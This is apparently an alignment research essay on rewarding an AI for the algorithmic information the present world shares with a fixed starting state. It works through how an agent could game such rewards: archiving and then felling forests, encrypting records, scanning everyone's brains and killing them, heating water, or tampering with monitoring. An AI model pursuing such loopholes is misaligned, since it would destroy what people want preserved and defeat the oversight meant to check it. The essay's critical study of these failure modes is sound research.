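That argument doesn't work for two individual strings, because they have no probabilities. Grünwald and Vitányi credit the mathematician Leonid Levin with discovering that a similar law still holds for them. Levin stated it without proofs in *Laws of Information Conservation (Nongrowth) and Aspects of the Foundation of Probability Theory* (1974). His *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), which first appeared in 1984, offers the analogy that "torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime" and proves the law for finite objects.

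The proof idea is short. Suppose the agent starts with raw material r and runs a program q that turns it into a product z. Anyone who has r can recover the original o by first running q to get z and then using whatever z reveals about o. This route costs the length of q plus K(o|z), and the shortest route can't cost more:

K(o|r) ≤ K(q) + K(o|z)

Subtracting both sides from K(o) and rearranging gives

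I(o:z) ≤ I(o:r) + K(q)

up to the usual small terms. If the raw material has nothing to do with o, then the product shares at most about as many bits with o as the program is long. The allowance for the program is necessary because somebody could have copied part of o into it. A program written without reference to o would normally add far less than its full length.

The law holds to within a constant only if the free input in the definition of shared information is a shortest program, as in the theorem on describing two states together. *Forbidden Information* notes that the law fails for the simpler expression K(p) − K(p|o), even when the processing just cuts a string in half, though the error is again only logarithmic.

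Random bits need a separate argument, because no short program produces them. Let r be a string of n coin tosses. Writing it out takes about n bits, so K(r) is at most about n. If r shares k bits with o, somebody who has o can describe r in about n − k bits. The chance of this is at most about 2⁻ᵏ, by the same counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible. This bound doesn't depend on n, so tossing more coins doesn't help.

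A random string has about a one in a trillion chance of sharing k = 40 bits of information with the original state o. It would recover 100 bits, a quarter of the 400-bit forest, about once in 10³⁰ attempts. An agent could make many attempts and keep the best match, but each doubling of the number of attempts gains only about one more bit, so a trillion attempts would gain about 40. The agent would also have to compare the attempts with o to find the best one, and an agent that can consult o has easier ways to preserve it.

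Levin's result covers any combination of computation and chance, so using both together does no better than using either alone. Vereshchagin proves this for random additions to infinite sequences, and he says no proof had been published before. He shows that the average of 2 raised to the number of bits gained is at most a constant, so large gains must be exponentially rare.

Patterns that no program can generate are a harder case. In the previous section, the ideal world for a reward based on sophistication was a table of facts about which programs halt. Levin postulates, but does not prove, that an object specified by a mathematical property shares almost no information with one produced by a physical process, beyond the few bits needed to refer to each of them. One of his examples compares the library of all mathematical publications with the set of all true arithmetical statements of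 fewer than 10¹⁰ symbols. If he is right, even an agent that somehow obtained the table of halting programs would receive almost no reward for it.

The law also applies after a loss. Suppose a fire destroys half the forest and every trace of what stood there. The world then develops through physical laws, which have a short description, and random events unrelated to the old trees, and neither can restore the lost bits. An agent that burns the forest therefore can't regain the reward by growing something else later, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. This holds only if p describes the whole world, because otherwise a record outside the description could restore the lost bits.

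People use the same principle to detect plagiarism. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) treats algorithmic information shared by two single objects as a sign of a causal link, such as one author copying another or both copying a third. The shared parts are evidence only if they aren't too easy to produce independently. Two books that both print the first thousand digits of π share very little algorithmic information, because a short program produces the digits. In effect, I(o:p) rewards the agent for how much of the present world descends from the original one, with very little reward for mere resemblance.

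### What the reward blocks and what it ignores

Suppose K(o) is a billion bits, half describing a forest and half describing a city, and the two halves share no information. An agent "razes" something if it destroys every trace of it and keeps no record.

| What the agent does | Shared information, in bits |
|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 1,000,000,000 |
| Builds a thousand copies of both | 1,000,000,000 |
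| Keeps both and puts a trillion random bits on empty land | 1,000,000,000 |
| Razes the city and puts a trillion random bits there | about 500,000,000 |
| Razes both and puts a trillion random bits there | almost certainly under 50 |
| Razes both and covers the land with a pattern from a 10,000-bit program | at most about 10,000 |

Each lost bit of information about the original state lowers the reward by one point, and no amount of new material, whether noise or invented patterns, makes up for the loss. This improves on the absolute and conditional rewards.

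As in the forest example, the agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for adding noise beside an intact original, so its other incentives determine whether it does. If its designers also reward it for making paperclips, it has no reason to leave the empty land empty. The agent does lose some reward if it adds so much noise that the original takes work to find, because the lost information then includes the directions for finding it. But directions to one place among a trillion take only about 40 bits, so this loss does little to deter the agent.

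A designer could penalise added noise by rewarding the shared fraction instead of the shared amount. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* describes such a measure, which divides the shared information by the complexity of the more complex object. In the 1,000-bit world from the first section, an untouched forest would score 1 and a forest surrounded by noise would score 400/1,000, or 0.4. But a forest with 100 bits of natural growth would score only 0.8, the same as one with 100 bits of noise, because the fraction penalises anything new. The shared amount ignores additions, so it would be 400 bits in all these cases.

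The law also does not restrict what the agent makes from o itself. Unlike the uninformed witness in Levin's analogy, an agent that has studied the forest can make archives and scrambled copies that share every bit of information with the original, which the next section covers.

### The Shannon version and the known start

It may seem simpler to use Shannon's mutual information, which is more familiar and easier to estimate. For random variables O and P, standing for the starting and present states,

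I(O;P) = H(O) − H(O|P)

where H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. H(O|P) is the uncertainty about the starting state that remains after somebody sees the present one.

The difficulty is that the designer usually knows the starting state. There is one real world and one moment when the AI is switched on. If O can take only one value, its entropy H(O) is zero. Mutual information can't be negative or exceed H(O), so it is zero whatever the agent does, and the agent would earn the same reward for preserving the Earth as for reducing it to gas.

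The algorithmic version doesn't have this problem. Grünwald and Vitányi discuss a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one string. Its entropy is zero, but the string may have a Kolmogorov complexity greater than its length. The string's information is in the distribution, since anyone who has a description of the distribution can work out the string. Shannon's measure treats the distribution as already known, so it doesn't count that information.

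A designer who wants the Shannon version must therefore supply a distribution over many starting states, and the choice of distribution determines what the reward protects. Suppose there are only two equally likely starting worlds, one with a forest in the north valley and the other with a forest in the south valley. The entropy is one bit, so the reward cannot exceed one bit. An agent could earn the full reward by levelling the forest and leaving a signpost marked "north" or "south" to record where it stood.

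More starting worlds would help, but the reward would still protect only what varies between them, even if what they share matters more. If every starting world contains people, their presence is certain from the start, so the agent loses no reward by erasing that fact. It would lose reward only for erasing details that differ between worlds, such as who the people were and where they lived.

The two versions agree in some cases. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the average algorithmic information shared by two strings differs from their Shannon mutual information by at most about twice the complexity of the joint distribution. The error is small if a short program generates thousands of random practice worlds and the agent's behaviour is also easy to describe. For a distribution centred on the actual Earth, the error could be as large as all the information the designer wanted to protect.

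Shannon information is also an average over all possible histories, so it doesn't score the one that happened. The obvious score for a single outcome is how much seeing it reduces uncertainty about O. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that this can be negative, since an observation may leave an observer less certain than before. An agent could then get a negative score in one run even though its behaviour preserves information on average. Algorithmic shared information can't be negative, apart from the usual constant.

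### Sharing information between consecutive states

*Using Information Theory to tackle AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post by Salami, proposes a reward that resembles I(O;P) but has a moving anchor. It compares each state of the world with the state just before it and tells the agent to maximise

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁ | π)

where Sₜ is the current state, Sₜ₊₁ is the next one and π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

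Salami assumes that the world changes only because of people's values and errors. People look at the current state and imagine an ideal next state, but mistakes and accidents distort what actually follows. Salami treats this as a message passing through a noisy channel, from the current state to the ideal state to the actual next state. By the data processing inequality, the current state can't share more information with the actual next state than the ideal state does. Salami concludes that increasing the information shared by consecutive states should bring the actual next state closer to the ideal.

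The inequality is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. High mutual information means that somebody who knows one state can work out the other, not that the two are alike. A machine that reliably did the opposite of what people wanted could share as much information with their wishes as one that fulfilled them. Salami lists a related doubt, that passing the real state through a hypothetical one may invalidate the whole framing. The post also offers no direct test, because Salami removed its experiments after finding an error in the algorithm's implementation. Salami instead cited papers in which robots with similar objectives explored their surroundings.

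A commenter made much the same objection, saying that mutual information is far from the usual meaning of "error". Any deterministic rule for getting from one state to the next would maximise mutual information, however much the rule changed the world. (Strictly, the rule must also keep different states different. A rule that turns everything into blank ground is deterministic, but its result has no information in common with the original state.) The commenter added that living people would be a source of randomness to an AI that can't predict them perfectly, and dead people would be much easier to predict, so the objective would encourage the AI to take control of the world and even kill everyone.

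Salami replied by splitting the objective into two terms:

I(Sₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ)

The second term rewards predictability, but the first rewards diverse next states. Salami hoped this would somewhat account for people, since they are trying to improve a complex system.

A dial with eight positions illustrates how far the reply works. Suppose an observer considers all eight equally likely before each step, so the entropy of the current position is three bits.

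| What happens to the dial | H(next) | H(next\|current) | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Clockwork moves it on by one place | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A person spins it at random | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The agent jams it at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Salami is right that the agent has no reason to jam the dial, because a world in which nothing varies scores zero. But a person spinning the dial also scores zero, because the spinning makes the next position exactly as unpredictable as it is diverse, and the two terms cancel. The objective rewards only diversity that can be predicted from the current state, and clockwork produces more of that than people do.

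The commenter's example slightly overstates the problem, though. If the person leaves the dial alone and writes the results of coin tosses in a notebook, each toss adds one bit to both terms and the total stays the same. Unpredictable people reduce the agent's reward only when they disturb something that would otherwise carry information forward, or occupy space that the agent could use for clockwork. In the real world they do both all the time, so the objection still stands.

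The moving anchor also removes the upper limit on the reward. An agent could toss a trillion coins once and then preserve the sequence of results. Each later state would share those results with the state before it, which would add about a trillion bits to the reward at every step. A fixed anchor prevents the agent from earning reward for fabricated patterns like this one.

The commenter recommended instead penalising the AI for departing from a policy that people know to be safe. The penalty would be the **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. If the AI always takes an action that the safe policy would take one time in a thousand, the penalty for that choice is about ten bits. Mutual information is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the actual joint distribution of two variables and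 the one they would have if they were independent. It measures how strongly two states depend on each other, while the commenter's penalty compares the behaviour of two policies.

Salami did not take this route because it is difficult to say what a safe policy would do in every possible situation, and because a penalty should be self-supervised so that it can scale with current systems. The first reason is good. If people had a safe policy for every situation, they could simply use it, and the penalty is mainly useful when they have one that is safe but not very capable. The second reason is weaker, because a reward that scales easily doesn't help if it rewards the wrong thing.

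### Whether a fixed anchor avoids the objection

A fixed reference state avoids much of this problem. Coins that the agent tosses after the start share no information with o, so tossing them can't raise the upper limit on its reward. Building new clockwork earns nothing either, however predictable it is. Unpredictable choices do not in themselves lower the reward, because the score depends on whether somebody could recover the past from the present. For example, a person who writes a surprising poem on a blank page hasn't destroyed any information about the past.

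Destroying something also lowers the score for longer under the fixed anchor than under the moving one. Suppose that under the moving anchor, a world with people earns five points per step and a world of clockwork earns ten. The step in which the agent replaces the people might earn nothing, so the agent would lose five points once and then gain five extra points at every later step. Under the fixed anchor, o always contains information about the people who were alive at the start, so if the agent destroys that information in the world, the score is lower at every later step.

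Part of the objection still applies to the fixed anchor, because people destroy information about the past. They plough up meadows, demolish houses, throw away letters and forget things. Each of these lowers I(o:p) unless a record survives somewhere, so the agent has a reason to prevent it even when it improves the lives of the people involved. People are also a problem under the moving anchor, but there it is because they make the future hard to predict.

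The agent also has no particular reason to prefer people alive. Simply killing them would usually lower its reward, because a dead body decays and loses information. But a living brain gradually overwrites its memories too, and after twenty more years of life it would probably hold less information about the day the AI was switched on than a perfectly preserved brain would. Unlike the commenter's AI, which had reason to make people predictable, an AI with a fixed anchor would have reason to keep them as good records of that day.

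## Archives, scrambled copies and simulations that keep the information

An agent that keeps people and forests only as records of the past has to compare them with other kinds of record. Shared information depends on whether a short program can recover the original state o from the present state p, not on what p is made of, so a hard drive can score as well as a forest.

In the 1,000-bit world from the first section, the forest takes up 400 bits and the rest is blank ground. If the agent copies those 400 bits to a drive and then fells the trees, it keeps all 400 points, because the full description of the forest can be recovered from the drive. A real forest, unlike this invented one, is compressible, so an archive of it could take up much less room than the trees and earn the same score.

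The agent could also scramble the forest, for instance by reversing the order of the bits and flipping every third one. A short program undoes this, so the scrambled forest also scores 400, ignoring small constants.

The agent can also scramble the forest with a one-time pad, which Manfred used to hide logical depth. It tosses a coin 400 times to make a key, then flips each bit of the forest for which the coin landed heads. *Cryptographic Nature* (2015) notes that the key has to be as long as the message. Nobody can learn anything about the forest from the ciphertext or the key alone, but anyone with both can reverse the flips.

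| What remains of the forest | K(p) | K(o\|p), lost | I(o:p), shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living trees | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| A copy on a drive | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| A scrambled copy | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| The ciphertext alone | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| The key alone | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| The ciphertext and the key | 800 | 0 | 400 |

Two fields of random dots therefore score as much together as the forest did, although neither field alone contains any information about the forest. If somebody erases either field, all 400 points are lost.

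These figures assume a typical key. Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, point out that the coin flips might all give zeros, which would make the pad useless. The ciphertext would then be the forest and would score 400 by itself. Encryption also makes no difference to the blank ground, because anyone can describe a row of zeros without help. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity and Quantum Key Distribution* (2008) makes this point about simple messages in general.

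Two states may share information that isn't in any particular part of either. According to *Communication Complexity of the Secret Key Agreement in Algorithmic Information Theory* (2020), shared information generally doesn't correspond to a common substring, and it is hard to extract from both as a single object. Romashchenko and Zimand give the example of a random line and a random point on it. Suppose the line's slope and intercept take 100 bits each, as do the point's two coordinates. Somebody who knows the line needs only one coordinate to find the point, so the two descriptions together contain 300 bits instead of 400. The line and the point therefore share 100 bits, even if no number appears in both descriptions.

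### What the original is worth once there is a copy

An agent with a perfect archive of the forest gets no further reward for keeping the forest itself. It gains nothing from felling the trees alone, but any other use for the land, such as storing backup drives, is enough reason to clear it.

If ordinary growth and decay erase 1% of the forest's surviving original bits each year, its score falls from 400 to about 242 after fifty years without an archive. An archive still scores 400 if somebody maintains it. An agent that cares about its future reward therefore has a reason to make the archive, and after that it has no reason to protect the forest.

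Imperfect scanning gives the forest some protection. If the best available scan captures 390 of the 400 bits, the agent loses ten points by felling the trees. But this protection shrinks as the agent builds better scanners, so it is weakest for the most capable agents, which people worry about most.

### Scanning everyone's brain

A commenter on *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* raised the same problem about people, asking why the machine wouldn't scan everyone's brain, store the data on a big hard drive in a maximum-security facility, and have robots kill every living person and start over. The commenter thought this might score better, because the stored version would be much more resilient to outside shocks.

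The author replied that the objective would not favour starting over, because that would ignore the computational gains humanity had already made. On resilience, the author compared the hard drive to freezing sick people until doctors find a cure, and thought this "still qualifies as maintaining human existence".

Neither answer is convincing. The robots in the example don't discard humanity's gains, because the scans contain them. And people freeze a patient in the hope of waking them later, whereas the machine would have no reason to wake anybody. Both the revised depth objective from the follow-up post and shared information give frozen people the same score as living ones, so survival in this sense doesn't require anyone to be alive.

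*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) independently predicts something similar for Musk's "maximally curious" AI. In its scenario, the AI would scan all humans, vaporise the originals because they are inconvenient, and use the scans to run mostly crude simulations. If crude simulations took fewer resources, the simulated people might be as simple as the citizens of the computer game SimCity. Eventually the AI would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

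An anchored reward would do better than curiosity. The agent would always have a reason to keep the scans, because deleting them would reduce its reward at every later step. It would also have a reason to make them detailed, since a SimCity citizen retains very little information about a real one. But it wouldn't need to run any simulations, because a stored scan already scores the maximum. A simulation that overwrites its starting state scores less unless the agent keeps a separate copy.

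A short story posted on a forum follows an AI whose makers tell it that not a single bit of information may be lost. At first this goes fairly well, as the AI tries to save lives and end wars because people's knowledge dies with them. Then it abolishes anonymity and proposes that computers and phones should never erase anything. In the end it dismantles the universe and stores only the laws of nature, reasoning that these laws encode everyone's thoughts and every life they could have lived.

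The story is a useful illustration, but it is fiction and so isn't evidence of what a real system would do. An agent rewarded for I(o:p) would not go as far as the story's AI, because laws of nature that fit into a short program share very little information with the actual world, just as a program that prints every 400-bit string earns nothing for the forest. To get full credit, the AI would also have to record which of all the possible worlds was the real one, and that record would be about as long as the shortest description of that world. It could still dismantle everything as long as it kept a complete archive.

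### Limits on how the original may be recovered

There are several ways to rule out archives and scrambled copies. The two depth posts argue for comparing processes instead of snapshots, and research on information for observers with limited computing power suggests a limit on recovery time. The other repairs discussed here, which restrict location, records and causal history, are extrapolations from the mathematics, not published proposals for this reward.

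Ordinary shared information does not limit how long it may take to recover o. In *Information Distance*, Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010) stress that computing time is "completely ignored" in their closely related measure. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages share a lot of information with the opponent's plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an analyst with an ordinary computer learns almost nothing from them.

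Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the observer can use. Applied to the starting state O and present state P, their definition is

I_V(P → O) = H_V(O) − H_V(O|P)

H_V(O) is the average surprise, in bits, when the best method in V predicts O without P, and H_V(O|P) is the average when the method is given P. The score is the difference between them, which equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible method. If V contains only methods for processing ordinary language, encrypted text scores about zero, and decrypting it raises the score. Unrelated noise still scores zero.

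This measure applies to random variables, so a designer with one known starting world has the same difficulty with it as with Shannon information. For a single world, the equivalent is to count only programs that recover o from p within a fixed time.

A time limit blocks scrambles that are slow to undo even with full instructions, such as a very long chain of reversible hashing steps. Without one, even burning a forest might not reduce the agent's reward. If p described every particle in a closed system with reversible laws, somebody could in principle run those laws backwards and recover the forest from its ashes, heat and smoke.

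However, a time limit alone does not block ordinary encryption, because the program that recovers o can include the key. Suppose the agent encrypts a billion-bit archive with a 256-bit key and deletes the key. The shortest recovery program contains the key and finishes quickly, so the agent loses only about 256 points out of a billion, even though nobody can read the archive. In Xu and colleagues' example, encrypted messages score about zero because V excludes decryption altogether, and a designer would have to do the same.

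The designer then has to choose which models should be able to use the information. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that translating a text into a language with a very complex grammar makes it harder for the same family of models to use, as encrypting it does. Whether the translation counts as preserving the text depends on which models the designer chooses.

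Plain archives pass any such limit on recovery because they are easy to read, but a living brain may fail it. Nobody can quickly read a person's memories from the arrangement of their neurons, so a limited reader can recover little more from a brain than from ciphertext. The agent could raise its score by extracting the memories and writing them out in plain text. A limit on recovery blocks some scrambled copies but makes the brain-scan problem worse.

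### Keeping the information in place

The designer could divide the world into plots and compare each plot only with its own past. Suppose the forest occupies ten plots of 40 bits each. The total reward would be

I(o₁:p₁) + I(o₂:p₂) + … + I(o₁₀:p₁₀)

where o₁ is the original content of the first plot and p₁ is its present content. A drive that holds the whole forest but sits in one plot now earns at most 40 points, because its contents do nothing for the other nine. This also rules out storing the brain scans in a single vault.

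But the agent can put a small drive in every plot, or scramble each plot separately, and still score 400. Smaller plots make this harder, but they also penalise more ordinary movement. If the whole forest shifts by one plot, as when its seeds spread and the old trees die, each plot holds something unrelated to its own past. The forest then scores zero, the same as if the agent had razed it. Migrating birds and people moving house lower the score in the same way.

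Adding up plots also changes what the reward protects. Identical plantations in two plots count twice, whereas the original measure counts their common pattern once. The sum also misses information that is spread across plots. If the reference state contained a ciphertext in one valley and its key in another, the sum would treat them as unrelated noise, and the message would add nothing to the total.

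### Leaving out the agent's own records

An agent that looks after a forest probably has to know a lot about it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) studies controllers that make some output of the world simpler than it would otherwise be. Ruffini counts a controller as containing a model of the world if the two share algorithmic information, so it doesn't need a replica. The more a controller simplifies the output, the more information it is likely to share with the world. If it makes the output 100 bits simpler, the chance that it shares 80 bits or fewer with the world is at most about one in a million, up to a constant factor.

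His result is probabilistic and concerns programs for the whole world rather than pictures of its trees. But it suggests that a competent guardian would store some of the reference state in its memory. If p includes that memory, the agent gets credit for remembering the forest even if the forest is destroyed.

The computer that calculates the reward creates an even simpler problem, because it needs a copy of o to compare with p. If the description of the present world includes this computer, then p always contains o and the reward stays at its maximum. The agent could destroy everything else without losing any reward. The reward therefore needs some version of this repair to work at all.

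Leaving out the agent's hardware blocks both of these copies, but the agent could still print the archive as a book and leave it in a library, or persuade a museum to keep a drive that holds it. The designer could exclude all records, but then the agent would have no reason to protect libraries, photographs or diaries, which many people want to keep. DNA and a person's memory of a childhood home are records too. Excluding only the records that the agent produced would be closer to what people want, but somebody would have to trace where every record came from, including those people made at the agent's suggestion.

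### Comparing processes

*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* argues that people who care about human existence care about processes continuing, whereas a description of humanity records only their state at one moment.

Comparing processes would exclude the hard drive, since nothing is running on it. It wouldn't exclude simulations, and the post's author didn't want it to, but expected the objective to select only simulations "very close to what we've already got". The formula can't determine whether such a simulation continues somebody's life or is just a very good copy. It also doesn't enforce the author's idea, since it compares states rather than processes.

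A designer could replace the snapshots with recordings of a whole year, and reward the agent for information that the latest year shares with the reference year. A frozen world would score badly, because its recording would contain one unchanging scene. But a year of ordinary life wouldn't get the full reward either, because people would have new conversations and different trees would fall. The agent would score best by repeatedly replaying the reference year, in a simulation or on a film set. The same people would say the same things every year, and all the original information would survive.

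To avoid this, the designer would have to reward the agent for preserving the rules of the process and ignore its particulars. Sophistication is meant to separate structure from accidental detail in the same way, but one person's life would then count as an accidental detail of humanity. Someone would have to decide which particulars may change and which must stay.

### Requiring causal continuity

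Finally, the designer could reward only information that reached the present through an unbroken causal history. This rule alone would not exclude copies, because a scan also has a causal history that leads back to the original. By the conservation law, nearly all the information that p shares with o must have come from o in some way. The designer therefore needs to specify which kinds of history count, for instance that a tree may grow from a seed but not from a file.

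Requiring every change to be small doesn't stop the agent from scrambling the forest if the designer measures changes in bits of information. Bennett and colleagues define the distance between two objects as the length of the shortest program that can turn either into the other, which is about the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x). A short reversible cipher is such a program, so the agent could scramble the entire forest in one step, and the distance between the original and the scrambled version would be only the length of the cipher's instructions.

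Physical change is a better measure here. A rule that no more than 1% of a forest or a body may change in a day would stop robots from scanning and killing everyone in an afternoon, but it would also prohibit an organ transplant or the clearing of a firebreak. A patient agent could still comply while replacing 1% of the forest with data storage every day for a hundred days. Some people would accept such a gradual replacement of their own brains, while others would regard it as a slow death, so a designer who adopts the rule has to decide whether gradual replacement is acceptable.

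The reward would also no longer depend only on o and p. Two worlds that are now identical could receive different scores because one grew and the other was manufactured. Somebody would have to monitor everything that happened in between, and an agent that could tamper with the monitoring could make a manufactured forest appear to have grown.

### Choosing which form counts

All five repairs require the designer to say what matters about a forest or a person. Shared information appealed to designers because it seemed to protect both without this step. The designer must decide whether an unreadable diary still counts as a diary, whether a person who moves to another country has been preserved, whether an upload is a survivor, and which records are part of the world worth protecting.

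These judgements require less than a complete theory of human values, and some are easy. Almost everybody would rather have a living forest than a drive that describes one. But the designer also has to get the hard cases right, because the agent will look for whatever form is easiest to maintain under its rules. If a rule requires the trees to be alive, their protection depends on the meaning of "alive", which the measure of information doesn't define.

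## Describing and measuring the reference state

The formulas so far treat o and p as strings of bits, so the designer has to decide what to record about the world, such as the position of every atom, a satellite photograph or a list of species. The reward can only reflect changes in what is recorded. The designer then has to use software that estimates Kolmogorov complexity, because no program can compute it exactly.

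### The finest description

A complete description seems safest because it leaves nothing out. Suppose it covers every particle in a closed system, which nothing enters or leaves, and that simple deterministic laws govern the particles. Anyone who has o can then compute p by running the laws forward for the right length of time, so

K(p|o) ≤ K(laws) + K(t)

up to a constant, where t is the number of time steps. A century contains about 3 × 10²⁴ femtoseconds, and a number of that size takes about 82 bits to write down. If the laws fit into a few thousand bits, nothing that happens during the century can raise the conditional complexity much above that. A war and a quiet afternoon score about the same. The agent's choices make no difference if the agent is part of the system, because the same laws determine them. If it acts from outside, its actions add at most the bits needed to list them.

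Deterministic laws can still destroy information about the past, for instance by turning several states into the same one. If the laws are also reversible, each state has only one possible past, and K(o|p) has the same small limit as K(p|o). Shared information then stays within a few thousand bits of its maximum whatever the agent does, so the reward is nearly constant.

The real Earth receives sunlight and loses heat to space, so it isn't a closed system, and on many readings of quantum mechanics some events are random. The rewards would vary a little more than they would in a closed, deterministic system. The extra variation would come mostly from radiation and chance, which have little to do with whether anyone is alive.

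In a reversible world, information can be lost only from an incomplete description. Suppose the world is a ring of 1,000 random bits, every bit moves along by one place at each step, and the designer records only the first 100 places. After 100 steps, bits from elsewhere in the ring have replaced all the bits in those places, so the designer's description has lost its 100 old bits and gained 100 new ones. A full description would have lost nothing, and the change to it, "move everything 100 places", takes only a few bits to specify.

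### Heat and mixing

A slightly coarser description might record molecules, but not precisely enough to compute their future. Most of its bits would describe heat. Based on standard thermodynamic tables, a litre of water at room temperature takes about 4 × 10²⁶ bits to describe in full molecular detail. The uncompressed genomes of everyone alive total about 10²⁰ bits. Warming the litre by one degree adds about 1.5 × 10²⁴ bits, roughly 15,000 times as many as the genomes, so an agent rewarded for conditional complexity at this level would heat water.

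Shared information has a similar problem with mixtures. Natural silicon consists of three isotopes, and their arrangement in one kilogram of quartz takes about 5 × 10²⁴ bits to describe. That arrangement can last for millions of years if nobody melts the rock. An agent rewarded for preserving this information would let every genome on Earth disappear to stop someone from melting the quartz.

A commenter on *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* expected some irrelevant small-scale property to dominate the depth formula, just as temperature and mixing affect the physicist's entropy far more than objects and people do. The author replied that h, the description of humanity, encodes higher-level features, so depth relative to h should pick those out.

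For shared information, the reply works if h leaves out heat. If h lists only genomes, the wiring of brains and works of art, boiling a kettle doesn't change the score. But then the protection comes from the choice of what to put in h. The author wanted h to cover everything that might be relevant. This thoroughness does harm when the measure is in bits, because each item counts in proportion to the length of its description. A description thorough enough to include the quartz would give it more weight than the people.

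### Two maps of one forest

A **feature map**, φ, is a rule that turns a full description of the world into a shorter list of features. The designer can apply it to both states, o and p, and reward the information that the two resulting lists share, I(φ(o):φ(p)). By the conservation law, this can't exceed the information that o and p share, apart from a small allowance for the length of φ. The feature map therefore only determines which losses of shared information lower the reward.

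Suppose a forest has 100 plots with one tree in each. Each tree has one of four species and one of four height classes, assigned randomly and independently, so recording either the species or the height takes two bits per tree. One map records the species and another the heights. The agent can either fell the trees and replant each plot with a seedling of the same species, or replace the trees with steel poles of the same heights.

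| Outcome | Species map | Height map | Both maps | Both, with 16 height classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest left alone | 200 | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Felled and replanted | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Replaced with steel poles | 0 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The species map ranks the seedlings above the poles, and the height map ranks the poles above the seedlings. Using both produces a tie. If a better instrument then makes it possible to record 16 height classes instead of four, each height takes four bits and the poles rank higher, even though nobody decided that height matters twice as much as species. None of the four columns would change if the forest lost every bird.

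The same choice arises in robotics. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, reward a robot for arranging objects in regular patterns. This is nearly the opposite of a complexity reward and has no anchor, but it also depends on a feature map. They describe a scene as a list of symbols and increase the reward as symbols repeat more often. If the symbols are the objects' rounded coordinates, the reward favours rows that line up with the axes of the table and is highest when every object is in the same place. If the symbols are distances between pairs of objects, the reward favours every kind of symmetry they considered, but in practice it mostly produced clumps. They preferred the horizontal and vertical offsets between objects, ignoring direction, which led to more alignment. The size of the rounding step sets how precise a pattern has to be.

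Sancaktar and colleagues could look at the patterns each map produced and keep the one they liked. A designer who wants to protect a planet can't do that, and would have to judge a map by reasoning about it or trying it in small worlds.

A feature map is in effect a list of what should survive, and complexity rewards were meant to make such a list unnecessary. Its level of detail determines how much each item is worth. Training a neural network to choose the features, as in the image measure that Buckley and colleagues use, makes the choice depend on the training data. Either way, choosing features brings values back into the reward, and carelessly chosen units can outweigh the care taken in choosing them.

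### Estimating with a compressor

Once the designer has two strings, the usual way to estimate their complexity is to compress them. Let C(x) be the length of x after compression. To estimate K(p|o), one joins the strings together and measures how much longer the compressed file becomes:

K(p|o) ≈ C(o followed by p) − C(o)

If p repeats material from o, a good compressor can refer back to it, so appending p to o adds little to the compressed length. The estimate of shared information is C(p) minus this added length.

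Cilibrasi and Vitányi turned the same idea into a measure of how different two files are, the **normalised compression distance**, which they set out in *Clustering by Compression*:

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here xy means x followed by y. The distance should be close to 0 for identical files and close to 1 for unrelated ones. People have used it to group languages, pieces of music and genomes without telling the program anything about them.

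An obvious test is to compare a file with itself. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (Cebrián Ramos, Alfonseca and Ortega, 2005) did this with several popular compressors and found that the result depends heavily on file size. *Using Algorithmic Information Theory and Stochastic Modeling to Improve Classification* (Cebrián Ramos, 2007) gives figures from experiments on a standard set of test files.

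| Compressor | Distance from a file to itself, within its limit | Beyond its limit | Limit on the two files together |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0 to 0.1 | about 0.9, rising to 1 | 64 KB |
| bzip2, best setting | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.9 | 900 KB |
| PPMZ | at most about 0.10 | no limit found | none |

The jump for gzip happens at 32 KB because gzip searches only the most recent 32 KB for repeated material. Cebrián Ramos illustrates this with the seven-letter string "drdobbs", which takes 14 bytes in a simplified version of the method. If the program can search back seven letters, it encodes a second copy as "go back seven and copy seven", which takes two bytes and gives a distance of 0.14. If it can search back only six letters, it can't reach the start of the first copy, so the second copy takes another 14 bytes and the distance is 1. bzip2 has a different limit because it splits its input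 into blocks of up to 900 KB and compresses each separately.

In *Clustering with Compression for the Historian*, the author ran into this by accident when comparing a text of about 39,000 words with itself using gzip, which gave a distance of 0.97.

Under an anchored reward, an untouched world can therefore look almost entirely new. Suppose o compresses to 10,000 bytes with gzip, p is an exact copy of o, and the distance between them is 0.9. The estimated conditional complexity is then 9,000 bytes instead of about zero, and the estimated shared information is 1,000 bytes instead of 10,000.

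Better compressors can handle larger files, but they still have a limit. Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, repeated the test on files of up to 51 MB, and all four compressors failed it. With PPMZ, the extra space needed for a second copy grew much faster than the theory allows. With lzma, a newer compressor, it jumped at around 8 MB. These errors also made the distance less useful for sorting Android malware into four families. With one example of each family for comparison, lzma was right 60% of the time, and bzip2 was right 30% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. With examples smaller than 200 KB, they reached 83% and 75%. A description of even one street would be far larger than any of these files.

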